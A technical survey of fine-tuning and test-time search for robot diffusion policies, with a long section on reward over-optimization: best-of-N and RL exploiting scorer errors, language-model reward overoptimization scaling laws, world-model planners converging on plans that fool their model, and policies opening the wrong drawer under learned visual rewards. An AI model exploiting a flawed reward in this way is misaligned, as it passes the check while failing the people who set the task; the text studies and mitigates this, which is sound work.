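Policy-gradient methods differentiate the log-probability of the policy's actions. The return only multiplies this gradient, so a success-or-failure label works as well as a smooth score. Algorithms usually subtract an estimate of the expected return first, so an action becomes more likely when the return is above the estimate and less likely when it is below.

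Diffusion policies don't fit this formula directly, because they give no simple expression for the probability of a finished chunk. Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO), solved the problem by treating every denoising step as a decision. Each step draws the next, cleaner chunk from a Gaussian with mean μ and a known spread σ, so its log-probability is

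ln π(Aᵏ⁻¹ | Aᵏ, O) = −‖Aᵏ⁻¹ − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant.

The derivative with respect to μ is (Aᵏ⁻¹ − μ)/σ². If the fresh noise shifted the gripper left and the attempt went better than expected, the update moves μ left. The reward arrives only after the last denoising step, when the robot executes the chunk, and every earlier step receives credit for it. DPPO reduces the credit for the noisiest steps.

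An episode of 30 chunks with ten denoising steps each contains 300 such decisions. Earlier researchers had expected this to make gradient estimates too noisy to be useful. DPPO keeps training stable with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much one update can gain from changing the probability of a decision. It also often trains a copy of the network for only the last few denoising steps and uses the original network for the earlier ones.

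Ren and colleagues report that their method performed best overall among RL methods for diffusion policies on common simulated benchmarks. They also trained a furniture-assembly policy in simulation and ran it on a real robot without real-world training data.

Later work kept the approach but tried to reduce the number of attempts it needs. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) treats denoising as a deterministic calculation, so PPO doesn't have to count each step as a separate decision. *D²PPO* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a regularization term and reports an average improvement of 26.1 percent after fine-tuning on simulated Robomimic tasks, and high success rates on a real arm.

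### Learning which noise to use

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto et al., 2025) presents DSRL, a method that applies RL to the starting noise w and leaves the base policy's weights unchanged. If denoising adds no fresh noise, w determines the action chunk. DSRL therefore treats the base policy as part of the robot and trains a small network, the noise policy, to choose w.

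One version of DSRL uses two value functions:

1. An action critic learns the value of executed actions from recorded attempts and their rewards.
2. The algorithm draws random noise vectors and runs the base policy on each. A noise critic learns to predict the value that the action critic gives to the resulting chunk.
3. The noise policy learns to choose noise that the noise critic rates highly.
4. The robot executes the result, records it, and repeats the cycle.

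The gradient in step 3 passes only through the noise critic. DSRL needs no gradient from the reward or the base policy, so it can steer a policy on someone else's server if the server accepts a chosen noise vector. Using two critics also reduces the number of attempts needed, because many noise vectors lead to nearly the same action. Once the action critic has been trained on that action, the noise critic can score all of those vectors without further attempts. On one simulated task, DSRL needed about twice as much experience without this feature.

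π0 takes noise with 50 × 32 = 1,600 entries, too many for a small network to control well. Wagenmaker and colleagues had the noise policy choose 32 numbers and repeated them for all 50 time steps. Random noise would practically never look like this, but π0 still produced useful actions from it.

In simulation, DSRL reached near-optimal performance on Robomimic manipulation tasks and three locomotion tasks with at least five to ten times less experience than rival methods, including DPPO. It also raised π0's success rate from about 20 to about 100 percent after roughly 10,000 time steps on a simulated pick-and-place task that π0's fine-tuning data didn't include.

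The real-robot tests gave these results, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise:

| Real-robot task | Base policy | Training attempts | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube into a bowl | Diffusion policy trained on 10 demonstrations | About 40 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Turning on a toaster | π0 | 80 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Spoon onto a plate | π0 | 65 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

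The spoon result could be chance, but the other two gains are large. On the cube task, a standard RL method that used the same demonstrations without the pretrained policy never succeeded after the same number of steps, even with human corrections during training. DSRL also improved a more general diffusion policy on three WidowX tasks, with 100 to 150 attempts per task.

DSRL limits each entry of the noise to a fixed range, usually with bounds between ±1 and ±3, because the base policy rarely saw larger values in training. It has no penalty for KL divergence from the base policy, so within that range the noise policy may settle on a vector that random sampling would almost never produce.

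This helps to explain how DSRL can solve tasks that the base policy never completes. In simulated tests with recorded data and no new attempts, one manipulation task went from 0 to 88 percent and another from 0 to 53 percent. If an episode takes 20 decisions and the base policy gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts, though every action it needs is common. Two other tasks stayed at zero. (The team tuned the noise range separately for each task, which flatters the results.)

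Wagenmaker and colleagues warn that a policy trained on very narrow data may not offer enough alternatives, and they have no way to predict how steerable a given policy is. In their tests on one simulated task, however, training the base policy two or three times longer hardly affected DSRL, which suggests that some overfitting does little harm.

### Two comparisons that settle little

Nakamoto and colleagues compared V-GPS with fine-tuning on four simulated WidowX tasks. Octo-small succeeded 30 percent of the time on average without V-GPS and 38 percent with it. Fine-tuning Octo-small on one of the datasets it had already seen lowered its success rate from 30 to 22 percent. A diffusion policy trained only on that dataset reached 12 percent.

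This result is weak evidence about RL, because the fine-tuning imitated demonstrations and used no reward. It shows that further imitating old data may not help, and that a value function can learn something useful from the same recordings. Also, nearly all of the V-GPS gain came from the eggplant task.

The DSRL experiments include a more direct comparison. In simulation with π0, V-GPS did not significantly improve success on a pick-and-place task or on a task in which two arms pass a cube between them, while DSRL greatly improved it on both. Nakamoto led both the V-GPS work and these π0 experiments, so inexpert use of V-GPS probably doesn't explain the difference. But DSRL practised on each test task and received its true reward, and a robot that has to do a new task at once can't practise. The result is therefore good evidence for learning from the test task when that's possible, but weaker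 evidence against selection itself.

### Turning searched actions into training data

Search at run time normally does not keep the good actions it finds, but two methods from 2026 save the actions from successful episodes and train the policy on them.

*ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) starts with gradient guidance from a learned prediction model, as in DynaGuide, and pushes each action chunk toward outcomes that resemble the demonstrations. It applies this guidance only when the robot has drifted from the demonstrations, but not so far that the model's predictions become unreliable. It also divides the task into phases, so a robot still reaching for an object isn't guided toward images of the object already in place.

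Afterwards, the system discards failed episodes and trains on the rest. The success label needs no gradient, although the guidance does. The researchers either fine-tuned the existing policy or trained a new one on the enlarged dataset:

| Simulated task, success (%) | Base policy | Guidance only | Fine-tuned once | Fine-tuned twice | Retrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 49.2 | 50.1 | 60.1 | 62.4 | 72.3 |
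| Square | 56.3 | 58.4 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 73.4 |
| Transport | 46.6 | 51.4 | 64.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| Tool Hang | 3.1 | 3.8 | 15.9 | 24.0 | 23.3 |

Guidance alone added at most five points. Training on the successful guided episodes added far more, partly because filtering for success added information that the guidance didn't have. Guidance still mattered, since the same amount of data from successful unguided episodes helped less. The second round of fine-tuning brought smaller gains than the first on all four tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that the prediction model, which they didn't retrain, fitted the improved policy less well.

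*Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026) samples eight action chunks from SmolVLA, a small VLA, and scores them by their predicted closeness to recorded successful actions. The scorer needs no gradient. The robot executes an average of the eight chunks, weighted by score, which has the same weakness as RoboMonkey's fitted Gaussian. After ten episodes, the system trains a small set of added weights on the averaged chunks from the successful episodes.

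The tests covered 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, with separate added weights for each. The researchers deliberately used a partly trained version of SmolVLA to leave room for improvement:

| Policy, average success (%) | One candidate | Average of eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 54.1 | 76.4 |
| Trained on its own successes, without a scorer | 63.7 | 80.8 |
| *Verify, Act, Distill* | 70.6 | 82.3 |

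With one candidate, the trained policy keeps about three quarters of the gain from searching over eight, and it doesn't need the scorer. If the robot continues to search after training, most of the further improvement comes from practice on successful episodes. Training without the scorer reaches 80.8 percent, and using the scorer in training adds only 1.5 points. Five of the 40 tasks got worse with one candidate, and ten did with eight. For a better-trained SmolVLA, the single-candidate gain was smaller, at three points (83.2 to 86.2 percent).

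A policy can improve by copying its own successes because, where the same actions always have the same effects, a policy that exactly reproduced its distribution of successful episodes would never fail. Ten episodes are far too few to reproduce that distribution exactly, and without a scorer, three of the 40 tasks produced no successes. Using a scorer raised the success rate during the practice episodes from 53.5 to 73.8 percent, which provided more training data as well as better actions.

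Hiratsuka and colleagues also tried RL on the noise with the same ten episodes. The success rate with a single candidate rose from 57.6 to 64.8 percent on one group of ten tasks but fell from 80.4 to 79.2 percent on another. Their version used the scorer's ranking as its reward, which DSRL does not, and DSRL had at least four times as many attempts on real robots.

### Training a flow policy with a critic

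A value function learned from success labels can supply the gradient that the reward lacks, but backpropagating that gradient through ten or more denoising steps can make training collapse.

*Q-VGM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working only near the end of denoising, where the estimate of the finished chunk is fairly accurate. The algorithm moves that estimate in small, fixed-length steps toward a higher critic value and stops when the value no longer rises. It then trains the flow policy to produce a velocity that leads to the improved chunk, so the robot doesn't need the critic at run time.

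On simulated LIBERO tasks, Q-VGM raised the average success rate of π0.5 from 84.6 to 90.7 percent using 150 recorded attempts per group of tasks. With further practice, it reached 98.4 percent, compared with 97.4 for PPO, and needed 5.3 times fewer episodes to reach 95 percent during training. On three real-world two-armed tasks, training on recorded attempts raised the average success rate from 66.7 to 98.3 percent.

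The fixed step length and the limit on the number of steps restrict how far an unreliable critic can move an action. The critic can still overrate a nearby action, and the test for accepting each step can't catch this error because it uses the same critic. During online practice, the reference policy is slowly updated toward the trained one, so small mistaken changes can also add up.

*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (AGF; Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) puts the critic's influence into a small separate network. During training, the method calculates how a change at each flow step would alter the critic's rating of the finished chunk, and the network learns to predict this. At run time, the network's output nudges the flow while the policy's weights stay fixed. A single number sets the strength of the nudge, and setting it to zero restores the base policy.

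AGF runs 3.6 times faster per step than QGF, a method that computes the critic's gradient at run time. Kim and colleagues report that AGF improved every VLA they tried, in simulation and on a real robot, and was competitive with a method that changes the policy's weights. AGF's critic estimates the return of the base policy, the kind of score that led to the choice of the chute in the example above.

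Q-VGM and AGF both derive their guidance from an objective that penalizes the squared size of each push rather than KL divergence. This penalty keeps the action near the original, but the optimal distribution under this objective is generally not the reward-tilted one. Comparing these methods with best-of-N at equal β would therefore be misleading.

### Cost and reach

| Method | Attempts at the task before use | Extra work per decision | Can the reward change on the day? | Reach beyond common actions |
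|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | None | N candidates and N scores | Yes, given a suitable scorer | Rare actions need many candidates |
| DSRL | About 40 to 150 real attempts | One small network | Needs new practice | Any action the permitted noise can produce |
| DPPO | Many, mostly simulated | None | Needs retraining | Can learn new actions |
| *Verify, Act, Distill* | 10 simulated attempts per task | None, or 8 candidates and scores | Only in the search | Makes good actions more common |
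| Q-VGM | 150 simulated attempts per group of tasks, more for online practice | None | Needs a new critic and retraining | Can learn new actions in limited steps |
| AGF | Recorded attempts for the critic | One small network per flow step | Strength yes, reward no | Can push beyond the policy's samples |

The zero for best-of-N does not include training the scorer, though V-GPS could use one value function with five policies and several tasks.

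Search and RL also need different kinds of reward. A search with 16 candidates at each of 30 decisions needs 480 scores per episode. Nearly all of them are for actions that the robot never executes, so they have to be predictions. DSRL on the toaster task needed the outcomes of 80 real episodes, and a person can see whether a toaster is on. RL can therefore use a much simpler and more reliable source of reward, but the robot has to make all those attempts, and someone or something has to reset the toaster each time.

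Practicing in the real world also carries risks that searching in a world model doesn't. A robot learning to handle glasses may break some, so much RL takes place in simulation.

Training is soon worth the one-off effort for a robot that repeats one task thousands of times. DSRL also needs little hardware. The team trained the noise policy for π0 on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory while π0 ran on a server, whereas fine-tuning π0 itself takes at least 22.5 gigabytes, or 70 to change all the weights. If a robot gets a different request every hour, practising each one is impractical, and search is the better choice as long as the scorer can interpret the requests.

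Search is also easier to change. If someone puts a vase on the table, an engineer can add a rule to the scorer, and the robot will follow it at the next decision if one of the candidates avoids the vase, whereas a trained policy has to learn about the vase first. Search and training also combine well, as the 82.3 percent for *Verify, Act, Distill* shows, so a robot can learn its regular task and still search when something unusual happens.

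### How long a scorer's mistake lasts

Only experiments can show which approach exploits a wrong reward more, but the design of each method determines where the resulting mistake is stored. Once someone notices the mistake, it can be undone in every method. In best-of-N, removing the scorer removes it. DSRL stores it in the noise policy, AGF in the guidance network, and *Verify, Act, Distill* in the added weights, and an engineer can delete any of these to recover the base policy. DPPO and Q-VGM change the policy's own weights, so recovering the base policy requires a saved copy.

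ReGuide's mistakes can last longer because they enter the training data. Each round adds its accepted episodes to the next round's training set. If one of those episodes is a false success, restoring an old policy doesn't remove it from the dataset, and the next policy trained on that dataset learns from it again.

ReGuide and *Verify, Act, Distill* both drop failed episodes from their training data, which removes many of their scorers' mistakes, since any overrated action that makes the task fail is dropped too. But both used simulation, where the success label is reliable. On a real robot, a learned reward model might have to supply that label.

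Suppose a policy asked to open the middle drawer does so 20 percent of the time and opens the upper drawer 10 percent of the time, and the reward model accepts both. In one of every three accepted episodes, the policy opens the wrong drawer. A policy that copied the accepted episodes perfectly would open the middle drawer 67 percent of the time and the upper drawer 33 percent of the time. Success as measured by the reward model would rise from 30 to 100 percent.

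## Why a longer search can choose worse actions

A search executes the candidate with the highest score. Each score is the candidate's true value plus an error, so picking the highest score favors both good actions and overrated ones. As a result, even a scorer whose errors average zero over all candidates tends to overrate the one the search picks. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

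Drawing more candidate actions raises both the best true value among them and the largest error in their reward scores. At first, a longer search usually chooses better actions, because most of a policy's failures are easy to recognize. But if a few failures score higher than real successes, a long enough search will find one, and the robot will execute it instead of a success.

### An example with three outcomes

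Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer, and each sampled action chunk leads to one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 0.20 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Opens the upper drawer | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Opens nothing | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0 |

This looks like a good scorer. It scores a random success above a random failure 94 percent of the time (0.75/0.80), compared with 85 percent for Robometer on the simulated drawer task.

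Best-of-N opens the upper drawer whenever at least one of the N candidates does, which has probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ. It opens one drawer or the other with probability 1 − 0.75ᴺ. The chance of success is the difference:

(1 − 0.75ᴺ) − (1 − 0.95ᴺ) = 0.95ᴺ − 0.75ᴺ.

| Candidates | Success (%) | Wrong drawer (%) | Average score of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 44 | 14 | 0.45 |
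| 7 | 56 | 30 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 43 | 56 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 8 | 92 | 0.69 |

Seven candidates give the highest success rate, and with 32 or more, the robot does worse than with no search. The average score keeps rising as candidates are added, so an engineer who watched only the score would miss this over-optimization.

Adding candidates helps at first because the scorer reliably detects chunks that open nothing, so the search can avoid them. Once nearly every set of candidates contains a success, extra candidates mostly add chances to open the wrong drawer.

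The error matters only if it raises a failure's score above that of a real success. If the upper drawer scored 0.59 instead of 0.7, the scorer would still be badly wrong, but best-of-N would choose that drawer only when no candidate opened the middle one. The probability of success would then be 1 − 0.8ᴺ, which is nearly 1 at N = 50.

Replacing the maximum with a softer rule doesn't remove the problem. The reward-tilted distribution follows the same course as β falls:

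| β | Success (%) | Wrong drawer (%) | Nothing opened (%) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52 | 21 | 26 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 57 | 39 | 4 | 1.28 |
| 0.05 | 35 | 65 | 0.04 | 1.86 |

The odds of opening the wrong (upper) drawer rather than the right one are 0.25 · exp(0.1/β), so the wrong one becomes more likely once β drops below about 0.07. The KL penalty does little to prevent this at small β, because the base policy already opens the upper drawer one time in twenty. Even a policy that always opened it would have a KL divergence of only 3 nats from the base policy.

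### The curve in language models

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward, because human judges would have been too expensive for the many thousands of evaluations they needed. They then trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's judgements, optimized text against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

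With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

d · (a − b·d) for best-of-N, and d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the whole gain is gone. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats) and then checked its predictions up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

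Using larger proxies and training them on more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Optimizing a wrong reward first helped and then hurt both methods, but reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N at each stage. Equal KL therefore doesn't mean that the two have optimized equally. Their results looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

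Ordinary random error can't explain the decline. If the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances V and W, and the errors average zero, then a candidate with score s has the expected true value

m + (s − m) · V/(V + W),

where m is the average true value. With V = W, half of any apparent advantage is real. The best of 10 candidates then appears to be 2.18 standard deviations better than average and is really 1.09 better. For the best of 50, the figures are 3.18 and 1.59. The scorer promises too much, but the longer search still finds better actions. Gao and colleagues conclude that their falling curves must involve errors with some other distribution or another cause. In the drawer example, the cause is an error tied to one kind of action.

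A follow-up asks how much optimization a proxy can support, given the data behind it. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence in nats. Their theory assumes independent, normally distributed rewards. If σ is the standard deviation, K nats can buy an average gain of at most σ√(2K). For the best of 10, at 1.40 nats, that limit is 1.67σ, and a perfect scorer would actually gain 1.54σ. The ln M term is there because a proxy can't identify the best among responses it has learned nothing about.

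The formula fitted the language-model experiments with R² between 97 and 99 percent. It implies that doubling the useful KL requires squaring the number of training comparisons. Because the KL of best-of-N grows only as ln N, the number of samples worth drawing rises roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The constants come from text, though, so an engineer can't use them to decide how many action chunks to sample.

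### More samples on robot tasks

Nakamoto and colleagues tested the effect of sample count on V-GPS in simulation in 2024. The base policy was Octo-small, and the tasks were to put an eggplant in a basket and to pick up a Coke can. The team compared a value function trained with IQL to one trained with the more conservative Cal-QL:

| Actions sampled | Eggplant, IQL (%) | Eggplant, Cal-QL (%) | Can, IQL (%) | Can, Cal-QL (%) |
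|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy only | 49 | 49 | 31 | 31 |
| 10 | 59 | 77 | 30 | 38 |
| 30 | 47 | 81 | 37 | 38 |
| 50 | 42 | 84 | 31 | 38 |
| 100 | 35 | 63 | 37 | 36 |

On the eggplant task, IQL did best with 10 samples. With 30 or more, the robot did worse than it would have without the value function. As the researchers say, Cal-QL was more robust to the number of samples, but it improved only up to 50 samples and then lost 21 points at 100. The can task shows no clear trend with either function. If each figure comes from 300 attempts, as in the paper's main simulations with Octo-small, its standard error is about 3 points. In that case, the declines on the eggplant task are far too large to be due to chance, but most of the differences on the can task could be due to chance.

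The difference may come from the training methods. IQL learns only from recorded actions, so its training never corrects an inflated estimate for an unfamiliar action, whereas Cal-QL has an extra loss term that does. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because Cal-QL also trained for a million steps and IQL for only 200,000.

A year later, Kwok and colleagues found a similar reversal when they used the V-GPS value function to choose among OpenVLA's actions in recorded situations. Beyond 8 samples, the chosen actions moved further from the human operator's. With the scorer from their own method, RoboMonkey, the error did not rise in this way up to 64 samples. The test measures action error, not task success, and it favours RoboMonkey because its scorer was trained to rank actions higher when they are close to the human's.

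The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) reports that RoboMonkey's action error falls as a power law as the number of samples increases. But that result comes from the oracle experiment, so it doesn't predict how well a learned scorer will choose from more samples.

A better scorer can postpone the decline. *DiVeR* (2026) trains its scorer with more weight on critical decisions. On long simulated LIBERO tasks, choosing among 32 candidates raised π0's success by 5.8 points over a single sample, while the best rival method gained 3 points. On a real Franka arm with 16 candidates, average success over four tasks was 71.9 percent, compared with 65.6 for a scorer trained without the weighting and 58.3 for π0.5 alone. These results show that 16 or 32 candidates aren't always too many, but not how many it would take for success to start falling.

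A longer search can do worse because it over-optimizes the reward or because the search algorithm itself is flawed. Ramesh and Mardani saw both problems in their image-generation tests. Trying more noise candidates per denoising step sometimes lowered even the score they were optimizing, because their algorithm ignores how each choice affects later ones. They saw over-optimization when the search could move far from normal noise. A brightness reward then sometimes produced completely white images, and a reward for small file size produced images of a single colour. Both rewards ignored the prompt, so a blank image could score well. To tell the two problems apart, an engineer has to record the proxy score and the true result together.

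### A planner that loses its own solutions

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, recorded both throughout a search. They studied planners that use latent world models, which predict the features that an image encoder would extract from future frames. The predicted cost of a plan is the distance between its predicted final features and those of a goal image. A standard planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), searches for a low cost as follows:

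1. Sample 300 action sequences, each with 25 actions.
2. Predict the outcome and cost of each sequence.
3. Move the sampling distribution toward the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Repeat for 30 iterations and execute the mean of the final distribution.

CEM searches without a generative policy, so it can try any sequence of actions, including ones that no trained policy would propose. All the tests were in simulation.

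After every iteration, the team executed the current plan from the same starting state. The effect was largest in Wall, a navigation task in which an agent must go through a door to another room. Cube is a manipulation task with a robot arm, and TwoRoom is another navigation task.

| Task | Success at the best iteration | Success after 30 iterations | Solved problems that the final plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
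| Wall | 0.56 | 0.39 | 52% |
| Cube | 0.68 | 0.64 | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 0.80 | 0.77 | 7% |

On the Wall task, the success rate peaked after 11 iterations and had fallen to 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling on all three tasks, by a factor of 30 to 200 in total, while the true cost in the simulator reached a minimum early and then rose.

Tian and colleagues also measured the selection effect directly on Wall by comparing 50 candidate plans from the same iteration. At iteration 10, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, but at iteration 20 only 44 percent did. By then, most of the real differences between candidates were gone, and the search was choosing mainly by the model's errors.

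They traced these errors to a mistake in the training data. In the video frames, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The world model learned both rates and predicted that an action would move the position only half as far as it really does, so CEM chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised final success from 0.39 to 0.82. The model's validation loss, the usual measure of prediction quality, had been normal and did not reveal the error.

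The drop on Cube is much smaller, from 0.68 to 0.64, which is a net loss of eight problems out of 200. The net figure understates the effect because the search lost 25 problems it had solved earlier but solved others late. This is evidence that the effect exists in manipulation, but not that it is usually severe.

### Why the bad plans are hard to recognize

An obvious response is to detect the bad plans and reject them. The team tested several detectors on problems that CEM had solved at some point, measuring how well each one separated later plans that still worked from those that failed. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

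The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Distance from the training data, a common test for unfamiliar inputs, scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. All of these scores use only the model's prediction, which the search has already adjusted until it looks like success. For 95 percent of the failing Cube plans, the predicted end was as close to the training data as a real frame would be.

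Checking the actions themselves worked slightly better on Wall, where many failing plans used extreme actions. The share of actions outside the training range scored 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube. Forcing every action into that range raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. Only 3 percent of actions on Cube were out of range, and the failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

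### The round-trip check

Tian's team proposes a fix that compares a plan's actions with its predicted future. A small network estimates which action would take the robot from each predicted state to the next, and the method penalizes the plan if its action differs from that estimate. On Wall, for example, the model predicts too small an effect for an oversized action, so the network estimates a smaller action than the planned one.

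The world models in the study predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same state, so the network estimates only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom it predicted the sum accurately (R² = 0.96), but a version that estimated the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

The planner then minimizes

predicted cost + w · (σ_c/σ_r) · r,

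where r is the average squared mismatch between planned and estimated sums. The ratio of standard deviations σ_c/σ_r puts the mismatch on the same scale as the cost, and w sets its weight. The check doesn't have to identify bad plans reliably. It only has to make them rank a little lower than good ones at each iteration.

Training the network took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and using it increased planning time by 0.2 and 3.1 percent, respectively. The network raised CEM's final success from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube. On Wall, the share of solved problems on which the final plan failed dropped from 52 to 10 percent.

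The team ran the same test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner that averages all the sampled sequences, weighted by score, instead of keeping the best 30.

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Lost by the final plan | Share lost | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
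| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
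| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

(For MPPI, the counts come from executing the average plan and the success rates from executing a sampled one.)

In the first seven rows, the planner lost at least 14 percent of the problems it had solved, and the check raised success in all seven, significantly in five. In the other six rows, the check brought no significant gain, and success fell in five. The researchers recommend not adding the check to those planners. An engineer therefore has to run the test before adding the check, and the test needs a simulator or some other way to execute many plans from the same starting state.

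The share lost probably overstates over-optimization a little, because it compares the final plan with any of the 29 earlier ones. A planner whose plans fall just above or below the success threshold would lose some problems by chance. But two of the shares are zero, so such losses aren't inevitable, and the largest shares are far too high for chance to explain.

Other remedies helped less. Stopping CEM at an iteration chosen on separate problems gave 0.56 on Wall and 0.68 on Cube. Tripling the number of candidates gave 0.45 on Wall and 0.59 on Cube. Penalizing disagreement among five world models gave 0.61 on Wall.

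It is uncertain how much of this applies to searching a generative policy's samples. A policy trained on ordinary demonstrations would rarely propose the oversized actions that caused the failures on Wall. In Generative Predictive Control, ranking up to 5,000 policy samples with a world model didn't lower the score on simulated Push-T, though CEM also lost few problems on Push-T. Methods that adjust actions by gradient, or otherwise move far from the base policy, lose part of the protection that comes from using its samples. Wang and colleagues similarly write in their survey of world models that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank policies but unsafe to optimize against if a policy can exploit its errors.

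### Errors over a whole episode

The drawer example covers a single choice, but V-GPS selects an action at every time step. Suppose an episode has 30 decisions, and one wrong choice ruins it. At each decision, 90 percent of the candidates are good, 9.9 percent are ordinary mistakes with low scores, and 0.1 percent are mistakes that the scorer rates above every good candidate. With N candidates per decision, the chance of a good choice is 0.999ᴺ − 0.099ᴺ, and the chance of finishing the task is that number to the power of 30.

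| Candidates per decision | Good choice at one decision (%) | Success over 30 decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 99.6 | 89 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 74 |
| 50 | 95.1 | 22 |

Both the gains and the harm from search compound over the decisions in an episode. Choosing among three candidates per decision turns a policy that almost always fails into a good one. With 50 candidates per decision, the robot examines 1,500 per episode, and on average 1.5 of them are mistakes that the reward overrates. An engineer who tested only single decisions would find 95.1 percent of them correct with 50 candidates, against 90.0 percent without search, and might reasonably conclude that 50 candidates work well.

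The KL divergence also adds up over decisions, so capping it at each decision still allows a large change in the robot's behavior over an episode.

A mistake matters less in a real episode when the robot can correct it. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations and lets the agent plan again. Plain CEM solved 54 percent of the problems with its first plan and 88 percent by the end of its second. On Cube, replanning helped much less, raising success from 64 to 70 percent.

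Replanning also works only if the next search can detect the mistake, which it can't in the drawer example. If the robot is reaching for the upper drawer, the scorer still scores that drawer higher at the next decision. Once the drawer is open, the scorer doesn't reward closing it and trying the middle one.

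## Wrong-object failures under learned visual rewards

The three-outcome drawer example simplifies a real experiment from *CriticHack* (Luo et al., October 2026), a study of robot policies optimized against learned visual reward models. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one instead. Luo and colleagues call this a wrong-object failure, meaning that the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name and fails the requested task. Training against the reward models made both successes and wrong-object failures more common.

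### Training on the drawer task

In the simulated cabinet, the upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. It counts as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer doesn't get that far and the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further. The labels come from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models never receive, so the reward models' mistakes can't distort the count.

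Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion policy with PPO, treating each denoising step as a decision, as DPPO does. Each run took 5,040 attempts. The runs differed only in the reward, which was Robometer's probability of success, RoboReward-8B's grade, or, in the control runs, the true opening of the middle drawer. They then tested every fine-tuned policy on the same 512 episodes. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of these episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent.

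| Reward used in training (simulation) | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs. The true reward, used with the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged, so the extra failures come from the reward model. The team later added three runs for each reward. Across all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the true reward, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 12.

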